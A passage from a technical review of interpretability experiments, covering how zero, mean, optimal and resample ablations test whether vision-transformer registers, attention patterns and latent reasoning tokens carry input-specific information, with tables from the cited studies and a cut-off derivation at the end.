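A similar question about image models is disputed. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector, or token, for each one. An extra class token summarizes the whole image. Darcet and colleagues noticed in 2023 that large vision transformers overwrite the tokens of some patches in uninformative areas, such as a plain background, with very long vectors. They added a few blank tokens, called *registers*, to the input and retrained the models. The very long vectors disappeared from the patches, and the registers seemed to have taken over their role.

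One side of the dispute cites probes as evidence that registers store information about the whole image. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original tests on the enormous patch vectors. In the largest version of DINOv2, a widely used image model, a linear classifier identified the main object from one of these vectors 68.3% of the time, compared with 50.0% for an ordinary patch. Accuracy at predicting the patch's position in the image was 7.6% for the enormous vectors and 45.5% for ordinary ones. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) probed actual registers and reported 83.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of object, not far below the 85.6% for the class token.

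Sun and colleagues argue that registers are biases, like the massive activations. In DINOv2 models with four registers, they replaced each register at the output of every layer with its mean over 10,000 training images. ImageNet accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.7% in the smallest of four models and stayed at 87.0% in the largest.

Both findings can be correct, because the probes test whether registers vary with the image and the replacement tests whether classification depends on that variation. A register can encode that the picture shows a dog while the class token gets the same information from the patches. Another result from Baxevanakis and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained classifiers on the class token and the average of the patches, and adding the registers as input changed accuracy by only −0.16 to +0.12 percentage points across three models.

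#### Zeroing, averaging and shuffling

Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) ran the fuller comparison in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, using DINOv2 with registers and its successor, DINOv3. They overwrote the registers at every layer with zeros, with averages over 5,000 images, with random noise of the same mean and variance, or with the registers of other images. For the last of these, they reshuffled the images at each layer so that the registers could not carry a consistent record of any image from one layer to the next. The table gives the results for the small models, in percent. Segmentation means labelling each patch with the kind of object it belongs to.

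| Registers | DINOv2 classification | DINOv2 segmentation | DINOv3 classification | DINOv3 segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.3 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 61.7 | 25.4 | 47.6 |
| Mean | 67.0 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Noise | 67.0 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 78.6 |
| Shuffled | 67.8 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 78.6 |

The three replacements other than zeros suggest that DINOv3 needs only register-like values in place of its registers. The zeros alone would suggest that it relies heavily on what the registers encode about each image.

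Parodi and colleagues also replaced the class token by its mean, and classification accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance. The classifier's only input is the class token, so a constant token had to produce the same answer every time. This result shows that the replacement code works, but not that the experiment could have detected a weaker dependence.

In DINOv2, the patch vectors after a replacement had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 to the originals, so the registers' content does influence the patches. In DINOv3, the similarity was at least 0.998. Parodi and colleagues count both as real changes, but the DINOv3 result is weak evidence that the replacements changed anything inside the model. DINOv3's registers may be nearly constant over these images, in which case shuffling them replaces each one with almost the same vector.

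*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) shows why cosine similarity isn't enough to tell whether a register is constant. In the largest DINOv2 model, the register with the largest norm has an average similarity of 0.9989 between images. A large shared component again causes the high similarity. Here it consists of a few extreme dimensions, which the next layer shrinks before its attention step.

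Lappe and Giese also tested whether the model uses its registers, by letting the class token in the final layer draw only on the patches or only on the registers. In the two smaller models, the patches alone almost reproduced the normal output. In the largest, the registers alone came closer than the patches alone, yet this model keeps its 87.0% with constant registers. Perhaps it normally takes the information from the registers but can get it from the patches when the registers are fixed. Or the registers' content may matter little, but how strongly the class token attends to each one depends on the image. Shuffling registers in the larger models would help decide between these explanations, but Parodi and colleagues tested only the two smaller sizes, in which Lappe and Giese found that the patches dominate.

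Jiang and colleagues added evidence from an OpenCLIP model trained without registers, in which they found about ten neurons that create the enormous patch vectors. Zeroing these neurons reduced ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. When they instead moved the neurons' activity to an extra blank token, accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The model's accuracy therefore depends on having the enormous vector at some token, which doesn't have to be an image patch.

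Information that a classifier doesn't need may still help with other tasks. In *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) passed features derived from registers to an image generator. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real images improved from 20.5 to 20.1. The gain is small and concerns generation, so it doesn't contradict the finding that classification works without register content.

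### Constant attention

In a transformer, attention is the step in which each token collects information from the others. Each attention head computes a matrix of weights, which says how much every token takes from every other token. These weights depend on the input, and many people regard this as the main strength of the architecture. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested how much trained language models rely on it. For each head, they averaged the matrix A over all texts in a collection D,

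$$C = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} A_i$$

and used C in place of A for every input. The tokens still exchange information, but in proportions that depend only on their positions.

Hassid and colleagues did this to BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, in two sizes each. Across six tasks, replacing every attention matrix reduced performance by 8% on average. Replacing half of them made little or no difference, provided they chose the heads that depended least on the input. The models that performed best before the replacement lost the most.

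The results for one RoBERTa model show why the mean is a better replacement than zero. Its score for recognising names in a text was 0.92. Replacing its attention weights with zeros lowered the score to 0.57, but replacing them with their averages across inputs lowered it only to 0.89, so nearly all of the apparent dependence on attention was on a fixed pattern. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, the score was 0.78 with the original weights, 0.66 with zeros and 0.69 with averages. The averages recovered only a quarter of the loss, so variation between inputs accounted for most of what attention contributed. On a test of grammatical judgement, the score fell by a third even with averages.

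Hassid and colleagues trained a new classifier on top of each altered model, and this classifier could adapt to the change. Their experiment therefore shows how much useful information the altered model still produces, rather than how well it preserves its original output. Performance fell more when they tested the models on filling in missing words, the task these models were originally trained on. They suggest that the larger drop reflects how specialised the models are for that task. ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task, did show a smaller drop, but it also started from a much worse score.

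Later work clarifies what constant attention cannot do. *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) replaced attention weights with uniform ones and found that doing so in early layers could make performance collapse, while doing so in deep layers hardly mattered. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) compared models with and without input-dependent attention and attributed most of the difference to induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and attends to what came after it. That occurrence could be anywhere, so no fixed pattern of positions can find it. The tasks Hassid and colleagues used probably need little of this kind of search.

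Two papers from September 2026 continue this line of work. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* fits average patterns to the heads of a small language model and tests them on a recall task and on ordinary text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* reports that replacing a trained model's attention with a fixed average over a large body of text changes some aspects of its behaviour relatively little.

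#### A nearly constant layer in a small transformer

In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, Bhargav and Gu (2024) trained a three-layer transformer to continue sequences in which each vector is a multiple of the previous one plus a fixed vector. The attention heads in the middle layer (layer 1, counting from zero) seemed to contribute nothing directly to the prediction. Mean ablation, which replaced these heads' outputs with averages over 1,000 samples, raised the mean squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

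Bhargav and Gu conclude that these outputs hardly depend on the input and that the heads are comparatively less useful. The small absolute increase supports the first conclusion, although the reported error doubled. Because the errors are given to only one significant digit, the true ratio could be anything from about 1 to 5. The second conclusion doesn't follow from mean ablation. They suggest that the layer adds a bias, and a model can depend completely on a bias, as the massive activations show.

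### The off-distribution objection

The main objection to all these experiments is that performance may collapse because the replacement puts the model in an off-distribution state, rather than because information is missing. For example, zeroing the registers in DINOv3 changed last-layer attention by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.177, while replacing them with their means changed it by 0.001. A change as large as the one caused by zeroing could well impair performance by itself.

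When zeroing a variable does harm, either the network needed the usual value or the unnatural one disrupted it. When zeroing does no harm, as in Phi-4, the network still works with an unnatural value, so it is fairly safe to conclude that it doesn't need the usual one, unless another part of the network has compensated. If the variable is truly constant, every replacement value is off-distribution and the problem can't be avoided, which is why the GPT-2 model with built-in biases is such useful evidence.

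Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, took the simplest precaution and ran their experiment with both zeros and means. When they zeroed groups of components that supposedly perform one particular task, this often damaged unrelated tasks about as much as that one. Their conclusions were the same with means.

#### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt a network's performance. *Deletion* removes information about the input that the network would have used. *Spoofing* inserts false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or processes it in a way it never processed any training input. Only the performance loss from deletion measures the importance of what the variable encodes.

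To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the variable with whichever constant does the least damage. In the notation used earlier, where Y(x, a) is the output when the input is x and someone forces Z to be a, this constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; E_x\big[L\big(Y(x, a),\, Y(x, Z(x))\big)\big]$$

The loss L measures how far the altered output is from the original one. No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. This applies to zero, mean and resample ablation. If a method draws its replacement at random, its expected loss is an average of the expected losses from the constants it might draw, and an average can't be smaller than its smallest term.

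With a linear readout and squared error, the best constant is the mean, so optimal ablation and mean ablation agree. They differ when the readout squares a variable that is either +1 or −1. Optimal ablation then inserts +1 or −1 rather than the mean, 0, and leaves every output unchanged.

No formula gives the best constant for a real network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. Replacing a component's value with this constant is called optimal ablation. They tested GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By their definitions, any damage beyond that of optimal ablation is entirely spoofing. If so, most of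 the damage measured with the usual methods on this task was an effect of the replacement value.

However, optimal ablation can't replace the other methods. It uses the replacement value that does the least harm, so any variable that is already constant scores near zero, even if the network can't work without it. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations would appear unimportant. The search also isn't limited to natural values, so the best constant could be off-distribution.

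#### When an unnatural state is harmless

Grant and colleagues measured how common the problem is. They looked at three popular kinds of intervention, including one that swaps learned directions between inputs. In all three, the altered states differed from the natural ones by more than natural states differ among themselves. This doesn't make the results wrong. If the next computation is ψ, a change v is harmless to it whenever

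$$\psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \quad \text{for every natural state } x$$

Whether this is enough depends on the claim. Suppose v changes two neurons so that their effects on the next layer cancel. A claim about the next layer's output still holds, but a claim about what either neuron contributes does not. Grant and colleagues also added a penalty for unnatural states when they trained the swaps. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence, and the swaps still predicted the model's behaviour as accurately as before. That is some evidence that this intervention's success had not depended on the unnatural states.

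### How the reference inputs decide what is constant

A mean is always a mean over some set of inputs, and so is a claim that a variable is constant. Take the linear readout again, with gain g, and let Z have mean m and standard deviation s over the test inputs. If the reference inputs have a different mean, r, then replacing Z with r has an expected squared effect of

$$g^2\big(s^2 + (m - r)^2\big)$$

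Suppose that Z is always 5 in the test set, the reference mean r is 2 and the gain is 3. Mean ablation then returns 81 instead of 0. Zero ablation is in effect the special case in which r is zero, and a poorly chosen reference set produces the same kind of misleading result.

But a different reference set isn't always a mistake, because it can suit a different question. As with the prompts about Merkel and Biden, averaging over sentences like the one about Mary and John keeps whatever they share, such as a signal that the next word should be a name, so the component that produces this signal looks unimportant. Averaging over ordinary web text removes the signal, which makes the component look essential. Researchers who want to study only how the model chooses between names often use a narrower reference, the same sentence with other names in it. Li and Janson call this a *partial* ablation,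 because the replacement still depends on the original sentence and may carry useful information about it.

Positions need to match as well. Hassid and colleagues moved the tokens that separate sentences to fixed places so that the average matrix would not mix separators with ordinary words. In LLaMA2-7B, some massive activations occur at the first full stop, whose position varies between texts. If that full stop is the twelfth token in only 5 of 100 reference texts, the average at that position will be about a twentieth of the massive value. Owen and colleagues avoided this by finding the massive activations in each text and keeping one average for those at the first token and another for those at later tokens.

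The number of reference inputs seems to matter less. When Parodi and colleagues varied it from 100 to 5,000 images, accuracy after mean replacement changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. The source of the texts also made little difference in Hassid and colleagues' experiments. When they computed the average attention matrices on a different dataset from the one they tested on, no score for the smaller RoBERTa model changed by more than 0.01.

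## Latent reasoning tokens that hardly change with the input

A language model that reasons in text converts its final hidden vector into a word at each step and takes that word as its next input. In *latent reasoning*, the model takes the vector itself as its next input instead. Researchers call these vectors latent tokens, or latents, and hope they can represent things that are hard to put into words, such as how a shape looks after a rotation. A typical visual model writes some text, outputs a marker that starts the latent phase, produces 6 to 12 latents, and then returns to text for its answer.

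In training, questions come with a helper image, usually a crop of the part of the picture that matters. A vision encoder turns the helper image into target vectors z*, the correct latents. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, summarise the training of four such models in one formula:

$$\text{loss} = \text{text loss} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(\hat z_k, z^*_k)$$

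K is the number of latents, ẑ is the model's own latent, ℓ is a distance between vectors, and γ sets the weight of the match. The model has no helper image at test time, so it must produce its latents from the picture and the question.

### From the picture to the latents

In February 2026 Li and colleagues examined three of these models, Monet, LVR and Mirage. For Monet and LVR they drew 100 test items from five collections of questions about photographs, printed text and tables. Because Mirage specialises in route planning, they tested it on puzzles about reaching a destination around obstacles. They computed the cosine similarity between latents at the same position for different items.

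The latents were highly similar across pictures, and even across tasks as different as reading a table and finding an object in a photograph. This similarity grew with each step. Within a single item, successive latents also converged, from the second step in LVR and by the fifth in Monet. Ordinary text and image tokens had low similarity on the same measure.

This comparison rules out the possibility that all vectors in these models look alike, but the latents could still share a large component that text tokens lack. That seems likely for Monet. Viveiros and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.91 among Monet's own latents and an even higher 0.96 among the targets it learned to imitate, although the targets come from different helper images. In the other three models, the latents were less varied than their targets. In LVR, for example, the similarity was 0.85 among its own latents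 and 0.22 among the targets.

A more direct test is whether a model's latents can be matched to their picture. For each of 300 pictures, Viveiros and colleagues ranked all 300 sets of correct latents by their similarity to the latents the model produced. The right set was in the top ten for 5.7% to 10.0% of the pictures, depending on the model, compared with 3.3% expected by chance. LVR's 10.0% is 30 pictures, where chance would give about 10. The latents are therefore nearly constant but carry a little information about the picture. The ranking may understate how much, because a component common to all of a model's latents moves the same few sets up the ranking every time.

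### From the latents to the answer

Li and colleagues tested the second link by replacing every latent in Monet with the same block of numbers, at every position and for every question.

| Benchmark | Monet | All latents identical | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 82.7% | 83.3% | +0.5 |
| HR-Bench-4K | 71.1% | 70.1% | −1.0 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 46.9% | 46.2% | −0.7 |

V*, a test of small details in high-resolution photographs, has 191 questions, so a gain of half a point is one more correct answer, 159 instead of 158. That is far too small to distinguish from chance. It is also a net change, so the table would look the same if the overwriting had made 15 correct answers wrong and 16 wrong answers correct.

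How well the experiment tests the second link depends on which numbers Li and colleagues inserted. If those numbers resemble Monet's usual latents, the experiment replaced a nearly constant variable with roughly its usual value, and the unchanged answers are weak evidence about whether the later layers depend on it.

The results for Mirage are more informative because Li and colleagues tried four replacements: a fixed block of numbers, the model's own latents with noise added, noise alone, and values close to zero. They matched the noise to the mean and standard deviation of the real latents. After its first training stage, Mirage scored 64.2% normally and between 64.0% and 65.0% with the replacements. After its second stage, it scored 77.0% normally and between 76.2% and 77.2% with the first three replacements. Values near zero made it repeat itself, and its score fell to 35.5%.

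The collapse to 35.5% fits a model that needs latents of ordinary size but makes little use of what they encode. Li and colleagues conclude instead that the models do not meaningfully attend to their latents, but a model that ignored its latents would not start repeating itself when they shrink.

#### Thirty new questions

Li and colleagues also tested what Monet's latents contain. They collected the latents that Monet produced for V* questions and wrote 30 new multiple-choice questions about the same parts of the pictures. If the original question was about an object's colour, for example, a new one might be about its material. With only the latents as input, Monet did worse than models that guessed from the text of the question. With the picture, it answered 23 of the 30 correctly, so the questions were answerable.

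This is good evidence that the latents are not a general record of the region. It is weaker evidence that they are empty, because Monet produced them for a different question and might have kept only the information relevant to that question. Monet had also never learned to answer from latents alone, so a probe trained on the latents could extract information that Monet can't.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained a model called CapImagine to describe the helper images in words instead of latents. When another language model rewrote these descriptions to lead to a wrong conclusion, accuracy on V* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. This shows that CapImagine relies on its written reasoning, but the test differs from the one on Monet because Monet's replacement latents didn't point to any answer. In Li and Janson's terms, the text experiment measures spoofing as well as deletion. Replacing Monet's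 latents with those from a question with a different answer would have been a closer match.

### Four models and four replacements

In May 2026, Viveiros and colleagues ran a broader set of replacements on LVR, Monet and two other models, ILVR and LanteRn. They first replaced the latents with ones made from a crop of an unrelated image. These latents have values similar to those in training but carry the wrong information, so if accuracy doesn't drop, it doesn't depend on what the original latents encode about the input image.

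Zeros and random noise carry no information about any picture. If accuracy holds with these too, it doesn't depend on the latents' usual value either, which rules out that they act as a bias the way the massive activations do. The fourth replacement, skipping, ends the latent phase as soon as it begins. This also removes the extra computation steps, which could help a model even if the tokens were blank.

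Finally, they gave the models the correct latents, in case the models' own were too poor to be useful. The table shows accuracy in percent on 3,000 questions from VisCoT, the main source of training data for all of these models except ILVR. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate the correct latents, and reinforcement learning (RL) is a later stage that rewards correct answers.

| Model | Own latents | Unrelated image | Noise | Zeros | Skipped | Correct latents |
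|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 62 | 64 | 61 | 59 | 60 | 63 |
| LVR | 73 | 73 | 74 | 76 | 78 | 77 |
| LanteRn SFT | 78 | 78 | 80 | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| LanteRn RL | 83 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 83 |
| Monet SFT | 76 | 75 | 71 | 41 | 78 | 77 |
| Monet RL | 83 | 81 | 82 | 85 | 83 | 86 |

Correct latents raised LVR from 73% to 77%, but skipping the latents raised it to 78%, so the gain is not evidence that correct latents help. No other model gained more than 3 points.

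Replacing latents with zeros can be a misleading test. It cut the accuracy of the SFT version of Monet to 41%, although the model scored 78% with no latents at all. The zeros therefore lowered accuracy without removing any information that the model needed for these questions.

Monet's RL version did not reliably finish with an answer when its latents were missing or altered, so Viveiros and colleagues appended the beginning of an answer sentence and let the model complete it. Otherwise, broken formatting would have counted as failed reasoning. On GQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions, ILVR scored 83.9% under every condition. It produced latents for only 1.1% of those questions, so there was almost nothing to replace.

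### Does one harmless replacement prove the latents unnecessary?

Viveiros and colleagues argue that if even one replacement can be made without lowering accuracy, the model's own latents are not necessary for that accuracy. The argument is valid if the replacement contains nothing about the picture and accuracy really is unchanged, because the model then reaches the same score without the information in its latents.

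A model may still need latents even if they hardly change with the input. On GQA, the SFT version of Monet scored 70.2% with its own latents and 69.8% with those of an unrelated image, but 41.7% with noise, 33.8% with zeros and 33.1% when it skipped them. It therefore needed realistic latents, but they could come from an unrelated image. On V*, ILVR fell from 63% to 46% when it skipped its latents, but stayed between 60% and 65% with the other replacements.

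The model could still be using the latents if they duplicate information it also gets from the picture, as in an OR gate. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* tested this by blocking every route from the picture to the answer except the one through the latents. On V*, LVR's score fell from 81.2% to 35.6% and Monet's from 79.1% to 36.1%, so their latents are not an adequate substitute for direct access to the picture.

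The same paper introduces CVRR, a model that scores 81.2% under this restriction. CVRR forms its latents from the question's internal vectors after these have taken in information from the picture, then updates them using the picture again. Latents can therefore carry enough visual information under this restriction, so the restriction alone does not explain why LVR and Monet fail.

#### Picking the best of four

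There is also a statistical problem with looking for one harmless replacement among four. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose that each replacement really costs 2 points on V* and changes whether the answer is correct on a tenth of the questions. The standard error of each measured difference is then about

$$\sqrt{0.1/191} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

The highest of four independent measurements is on average 1.03 standard errors above their common mean, which is 2.4 points here. The four differences are correlated because they all use the same normal run, so the bias is closer to 1.7 points. Either bias would hide most or all of the real loss. Viveiros and colleagues report that on V* and BLINK, another visual benchmark, every model had at least one replacement within 2 points of its normal accuracy. A model with a small real loss could easily meet that criterion.

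Their significance test has the same weakness. A combination of model and benchmark passes only if normal accuracy is significantly higher than accuracy under *every* replacement, and none of the 18 combinations passed. If each of the four comparisons independently had a 60% chance of detecting a real loss, all four would detect one only 13% of the time. Some individual losses were significant, such as the 2.9 points that ILVR lost on VisCoT with zeros as the replacement.

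Choosing the replacement before looking at the scores avoids this problem. Latents from an unrelated image are the natural choice because they are the most realistic. Swapping them in changed accuracy on the 3,000 VisCoT questions by between about −2 and +1 points. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on picking the best of four replacements, although the original latents may contribute a point or two in some models.

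### When the latents contain something new

Viveiros and colleagues suspected that models learn to ignore their latents because of the helper images. A crop contains only part of the full picture, which the model already has, so the latents made from it add little new information. To check this, they trained a version of LanteRn with blank placeholder tokens instead of latents. It scored 79%, the same as LanteRn with correct latents.

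They then masked the relevant region of each training picture but left the helper image intact, so the latents were the only source of the missing detail. The resulting model scored 75% with correct latents, 61% with latents from an unrelated image, and 59% with noise or zeros. This is a positive control for the whole study, but it shows only that replacing the latents can reveal a loss of 14 to 16 points, and doesn't show whether it can reveal a loss of one or two.

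In a second control, the model sees a Tetris-like shape before and after a rotation and has to apply the same rotation to another shape. The helper image shows the rotation. The test has 400 questions with four options each.

| Source of the latents | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct latents | 86% |
| The model's own | 33% |
| Helper image from another question | 30% |
| Noise | 26% |
| Zeros | 25% |
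| Model trained with blank placeholders | 34% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The model clearly uses the correct latents, although the task makes this easy. In the example Viveiros and colleagues print, the helper image seems to show the second shape already rotated, which is the correct answer. But the model can't produce such latents itself. Its own latents give accuracy 3 points higher than latents from another question, and no higher than blank placeholders.

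### Bypass and collapse are separate faults

Viveiros and colleagues use *latent bypass* for a model that answers without relying on its latents (a fault in the link from Z to Y) and *latent collapse* for a model that produces nearly the same latents for every input (a fault in the link from X to Z). The model trained on rotations shows collapse but not bypass. The latents it produces have an average similarity of 0.98 and match their pictures no better than chance, but its answers depend strongly on whatever latents it receives.

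Latents can also vary with the input and still have little effect on accuracy. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, built a model called MVH to give latents the best possible chance of storing visual information. Its latents have an average similarity of 0.68 between inputs, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for ILVR and Monet in the same study. Yet replacing the latents with zeros, random vectors or fixed vectors changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points in every tested version of the three models.

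Guo and colleagues then put the latents from one question into the run for another and counted how often the model gave the first question's answer. It did so in 5.3% to 12.7% of cases. They compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but that baseline is too high for a model that usually answers correctly. A model that ignored the swap and got 70% of the questions right would choose each of the three wrong options about 10% of the time. The observed rates are therefore roughly what we would expect if the swap had no effect.

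If the contents of the latents don't matter, something else must explain why MVH and ILVR do better with them. Guo and colleagues looked at the questions that each model answered correctly with latents and incorrectly without them. Most versions of the two models still solved 78% to 100% of these questions when the markers that open and close the latent phase were kept but everything between them was removed. Some of this recovery may be luck, since any change to a run will flip a few borderline answers. Setting the markers to zero, however, made some versions open one latent phase after another.

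A model can also need its latents even when its accuracy hardly depends on which problem they came from. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found this in *CALR* for RoT, a model that solves arithmetic word problems with latents that imitate pictures of a written solution. Its accuracy fell from 0.43 to 0.01 when they deleted the latents or replaced them with random vectors of the same length. Accuracy was 0.42 with latents from another problem and 0.43 with constant latents. Like the massive activations, these latents work as a constant that the model needs.

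Wei and colleagues found pure bypass in DLR, whose latents come from a fixed list of codes. The codes record intermediate steps of the solution, but deleting them lowered accuracy only from 0.53 to 0.51. Hiding the question from the part of the model that generates the answer lowered accuracy to 0.01.

Their own model, CALR, avoids both faults. In training, a separate reader must work out the answer from the latents without seeing the question, so the latents must contain the information the answer requires. Inserting another problem's latents reduced accuracy from 64.3% to 1.4%, although the question was still visible. From the current problem's latents, a decoder recovered 74% of that problem's intermediate values but only 7% of other problems' values. The drop in accuracy may exaggerate how much the model needs its latents, since another problem's latents also mislead it, but the drop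 leaves little doubt that the model uses them.

| Model | Do the latents vary with the input? | Does the answer depend on what they encode? |
|---|---|---|
| Monet, LVR, ILVR, LanteRn | Little | Hardly |
| MVH, DLR | Yes | Hardly |
| LanteRn trained on rotations | Little | Strongly |
| CALR | Yes | Strongly |

Other visual models show signs of progress too. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning (2026)* replaced latents while holding the rest of the context fixed and measured the probability of the correct answer. In its model, ReaLVR, the answer depended more on the latents it attended to most. Li and colleagues describe their negative result as a finding about current models, not about latent reasoning in general.

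### Latent reasoning in text-only models

Latent reasoning began with text-only language models. The two most studied methods are Coconut, which gradually replaces written reasoning steps with latents during training, and CODI, which trains a model's hidden state after latent reasoning to match its state after written reasoning. *Do Latent Tokens Think? (2025)* found that perturbing Coconut's latents had little effect on its answers, and described the latents as placeholders.

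Later studies show that this depends on the task. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) stopped both kinds of model after zero to five of their six latents and forced them to answer. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any latents. Models that reasoned in writing needed 47% to 98% of their steps before their answer settled. On arithmetic word problems, all the latent models needed at least some of their latents.

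A small Coconut model scored 98.0% on one set of logic puzzles, while a model trained to answer immediately scored 76.0%. But Coconut had also learned from written solutions, which the other model never saw. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models that could answer immediately, reason in writing or reason in latents, so that all three modes had the same training data. Coconut's advantage on the puzzles disappeared, and CODI's shrank to at most 0.4 points.

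On arithmetic, the latent mode ranged from 5.9 points better than immediate answers to 2.4 points worse. So even when removing a latent model's latents changes its answers, a model with the same training may do about as well by answering immediately.

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured how much answers depend on the latents by counting changed answers, so gains and losses could not cancel out. They set one of six latents to zero and let the model recompute everything after it. This changed roughly 10% to 20% of the answers to arithmetic problems in several models, and mostly less than 10% of the answers to commonsense questions. In the CODI model they checked, replacing the latent with its mean or with noise gave a similar pattern across the six steps, so the pattern is less likely to be an artefact of using zeros.

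The clearest case of real dependence comes from a small CODI model trained on chains of arithmetic in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026). The model receives a list of numbers. At each step, it multiplies a running value by the next number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 50. For 7, 3 and 4, the intermediate value is 7 × 3 + 1 = 22, and the answer is 39, the remainder when 22 × 4 + 1 = 89 is divided by 50.

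Liang and Pan changed the second number, which corrupts the intermediate value, and then restored the original activations at one position at a time. Restoring the first latent recovered the correct answer in about 80% of cases and the second in about 70%, while restoring the later ones recovered none. When they stopped the answer position from reading the latents and their markers, accuracy fell to 3.8%, close to the 2% expected from guessing among 50 values. The last number in the list reached the answer position directly rather than through the latents.

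On problems with four or more steps, Liang and Pan could usually decode only the last one or two intermediate values from the latents. They attribute this to how much earlier information the task makes unnecessary. With remainders after division by 50, multiplying by 10 turns both 2 and 7 into 20, so the difference between them no longer matters. With a prime number instead of 50, multiplication never merges two values unless the multiplier is zero, so the model has to keep track of the whole list. In that harder version, accuracy dropped and the intermediate values could be decoded from the latents only weakly or not at all.

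## Constant-input controls: repeating the experiment with a blank input

A constant-input control replaces the network's input, or the part of the input under study, with the same uninformative content every time. The replacements described so far instead overwrite something inside the network. For a model that answers questions about pictures, the constant input is usually a plain grey picture of the original size. The question, the answer options, the scoring and any intervention the researchers are testing stay the same.

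Researchers can then remeasure how well the model answers, what value an internal variable takes, and how much an intervention improves the score.

| Measurement | Result with the blank | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Falls to chance | The correct answers depended on the picture |
| Accuracy | Stays the same | The model scores as well without the picture |
| Accuracy | Rises from below chance | The model uses the picture, but in the wrong direction |
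| Internal variable | Varies between questions as before | The variation comes from the question |
| Internal variable | Becomes nearly constant | The variation came from the picture |
| Gain from an intervention | Disappears | The intervention relied on the picture |
| Gain from an intervention | Remains | The gain does not need the picture |

How to interpret the last row depends on the intervention. If researchers push layer 12 of the dog model towards "right" and the model answers "right", the same push should also work on a grey picture, because the researchers supplied the answer. If they instead only amplify whatever layer 12 already holds, an improvement in accuracy could suggest that layer 12 held the dog's position. An equal improvement on grey pictures would undermine that conclusion, since a grey picture has no dog in it.

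### Hidden knowledge of above and below

*Decodable Is Not Grounded* describes a case of this kind in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. Each question asks where one object is relative to another from the camera's point of view and offers two options, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. There are 518 questions about left and right, 376 about above and below, and 153 about front and back.

The model answered only 59% of the above/below questions correctly. Yet a linear probe on its internal state just before the answer got 94% of these questions right, compared with 63% for a probe trained on shuffled labels, so the internal state seemed to contain information about the correct answer that the model didn't use.

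The researchers then amplified the signal. They picked the 64 neurons that best separated "above" from "below" in a band of layers around the probe's best layer, added up their activity with the appropriate signs, and moved the layer's output along the above/below direction in proportion to the total. Accuracy rose from 59% to 79% without training. Left/right accuracy hardly changed, and the same procedure in layers 2 to 6 had no effect. These are sensible checks for side effects and location, but neither tests the picture's role, and the results with a grey picture gave a different impression.

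| Questions | Accuracy, real picture | Accuracy, grey picture | Gain from amplifying, real | Gain from amplifying, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right | 82% | 49% | +3 | about 0 |
| Above/below | 59% | 60% | +21 | +19 |
| Front/back | 31% | 45% | none | about 0 |

Nearly all of the above/below gain remained when a grey picture replaced the real one, so the gain can't be recovered visual knowledge. Left/right, the positive control, fell to chance, which shows that the grey picture does remove the information the model needs when it relies on the image.

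The front/back results are unusual. With 153 questions, the standard error is about 4 points, so 45% is consistent with guessing, but 31% is too low. The model must be using information from the picture but tending to draw the opposite conclusion from it. Asking about "closer" and "farther" instead of "front" and "back" didn't help.

#### What was the default answer?

The paper attributes the above/below result to a habit of answering "above", which can explain only part of it. The model got about 99% of the "above" questions right but only 40% of the "below" questions, which make up 69% of the set. Its *balanced accuracy* on grey pictures, the average of its accuracies on the two kinds of question, was 70%, while a model that always gives the same answer would score 50%. The wording of the questions must therefore help, perhaps because some pairs of objects, such as a lamp and a carpet,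 have a usual arrangement.

The reported gains also make it possible to work out roughly what the amplification did. It brought ordinary accuracy to 79% and balanced accuracy to about 84%. If a is the new accuracy on "above" questions and b the new accuracy on "below" questions, then

$$0.31a + 0.69b = 0.79, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b) = 0.84$$

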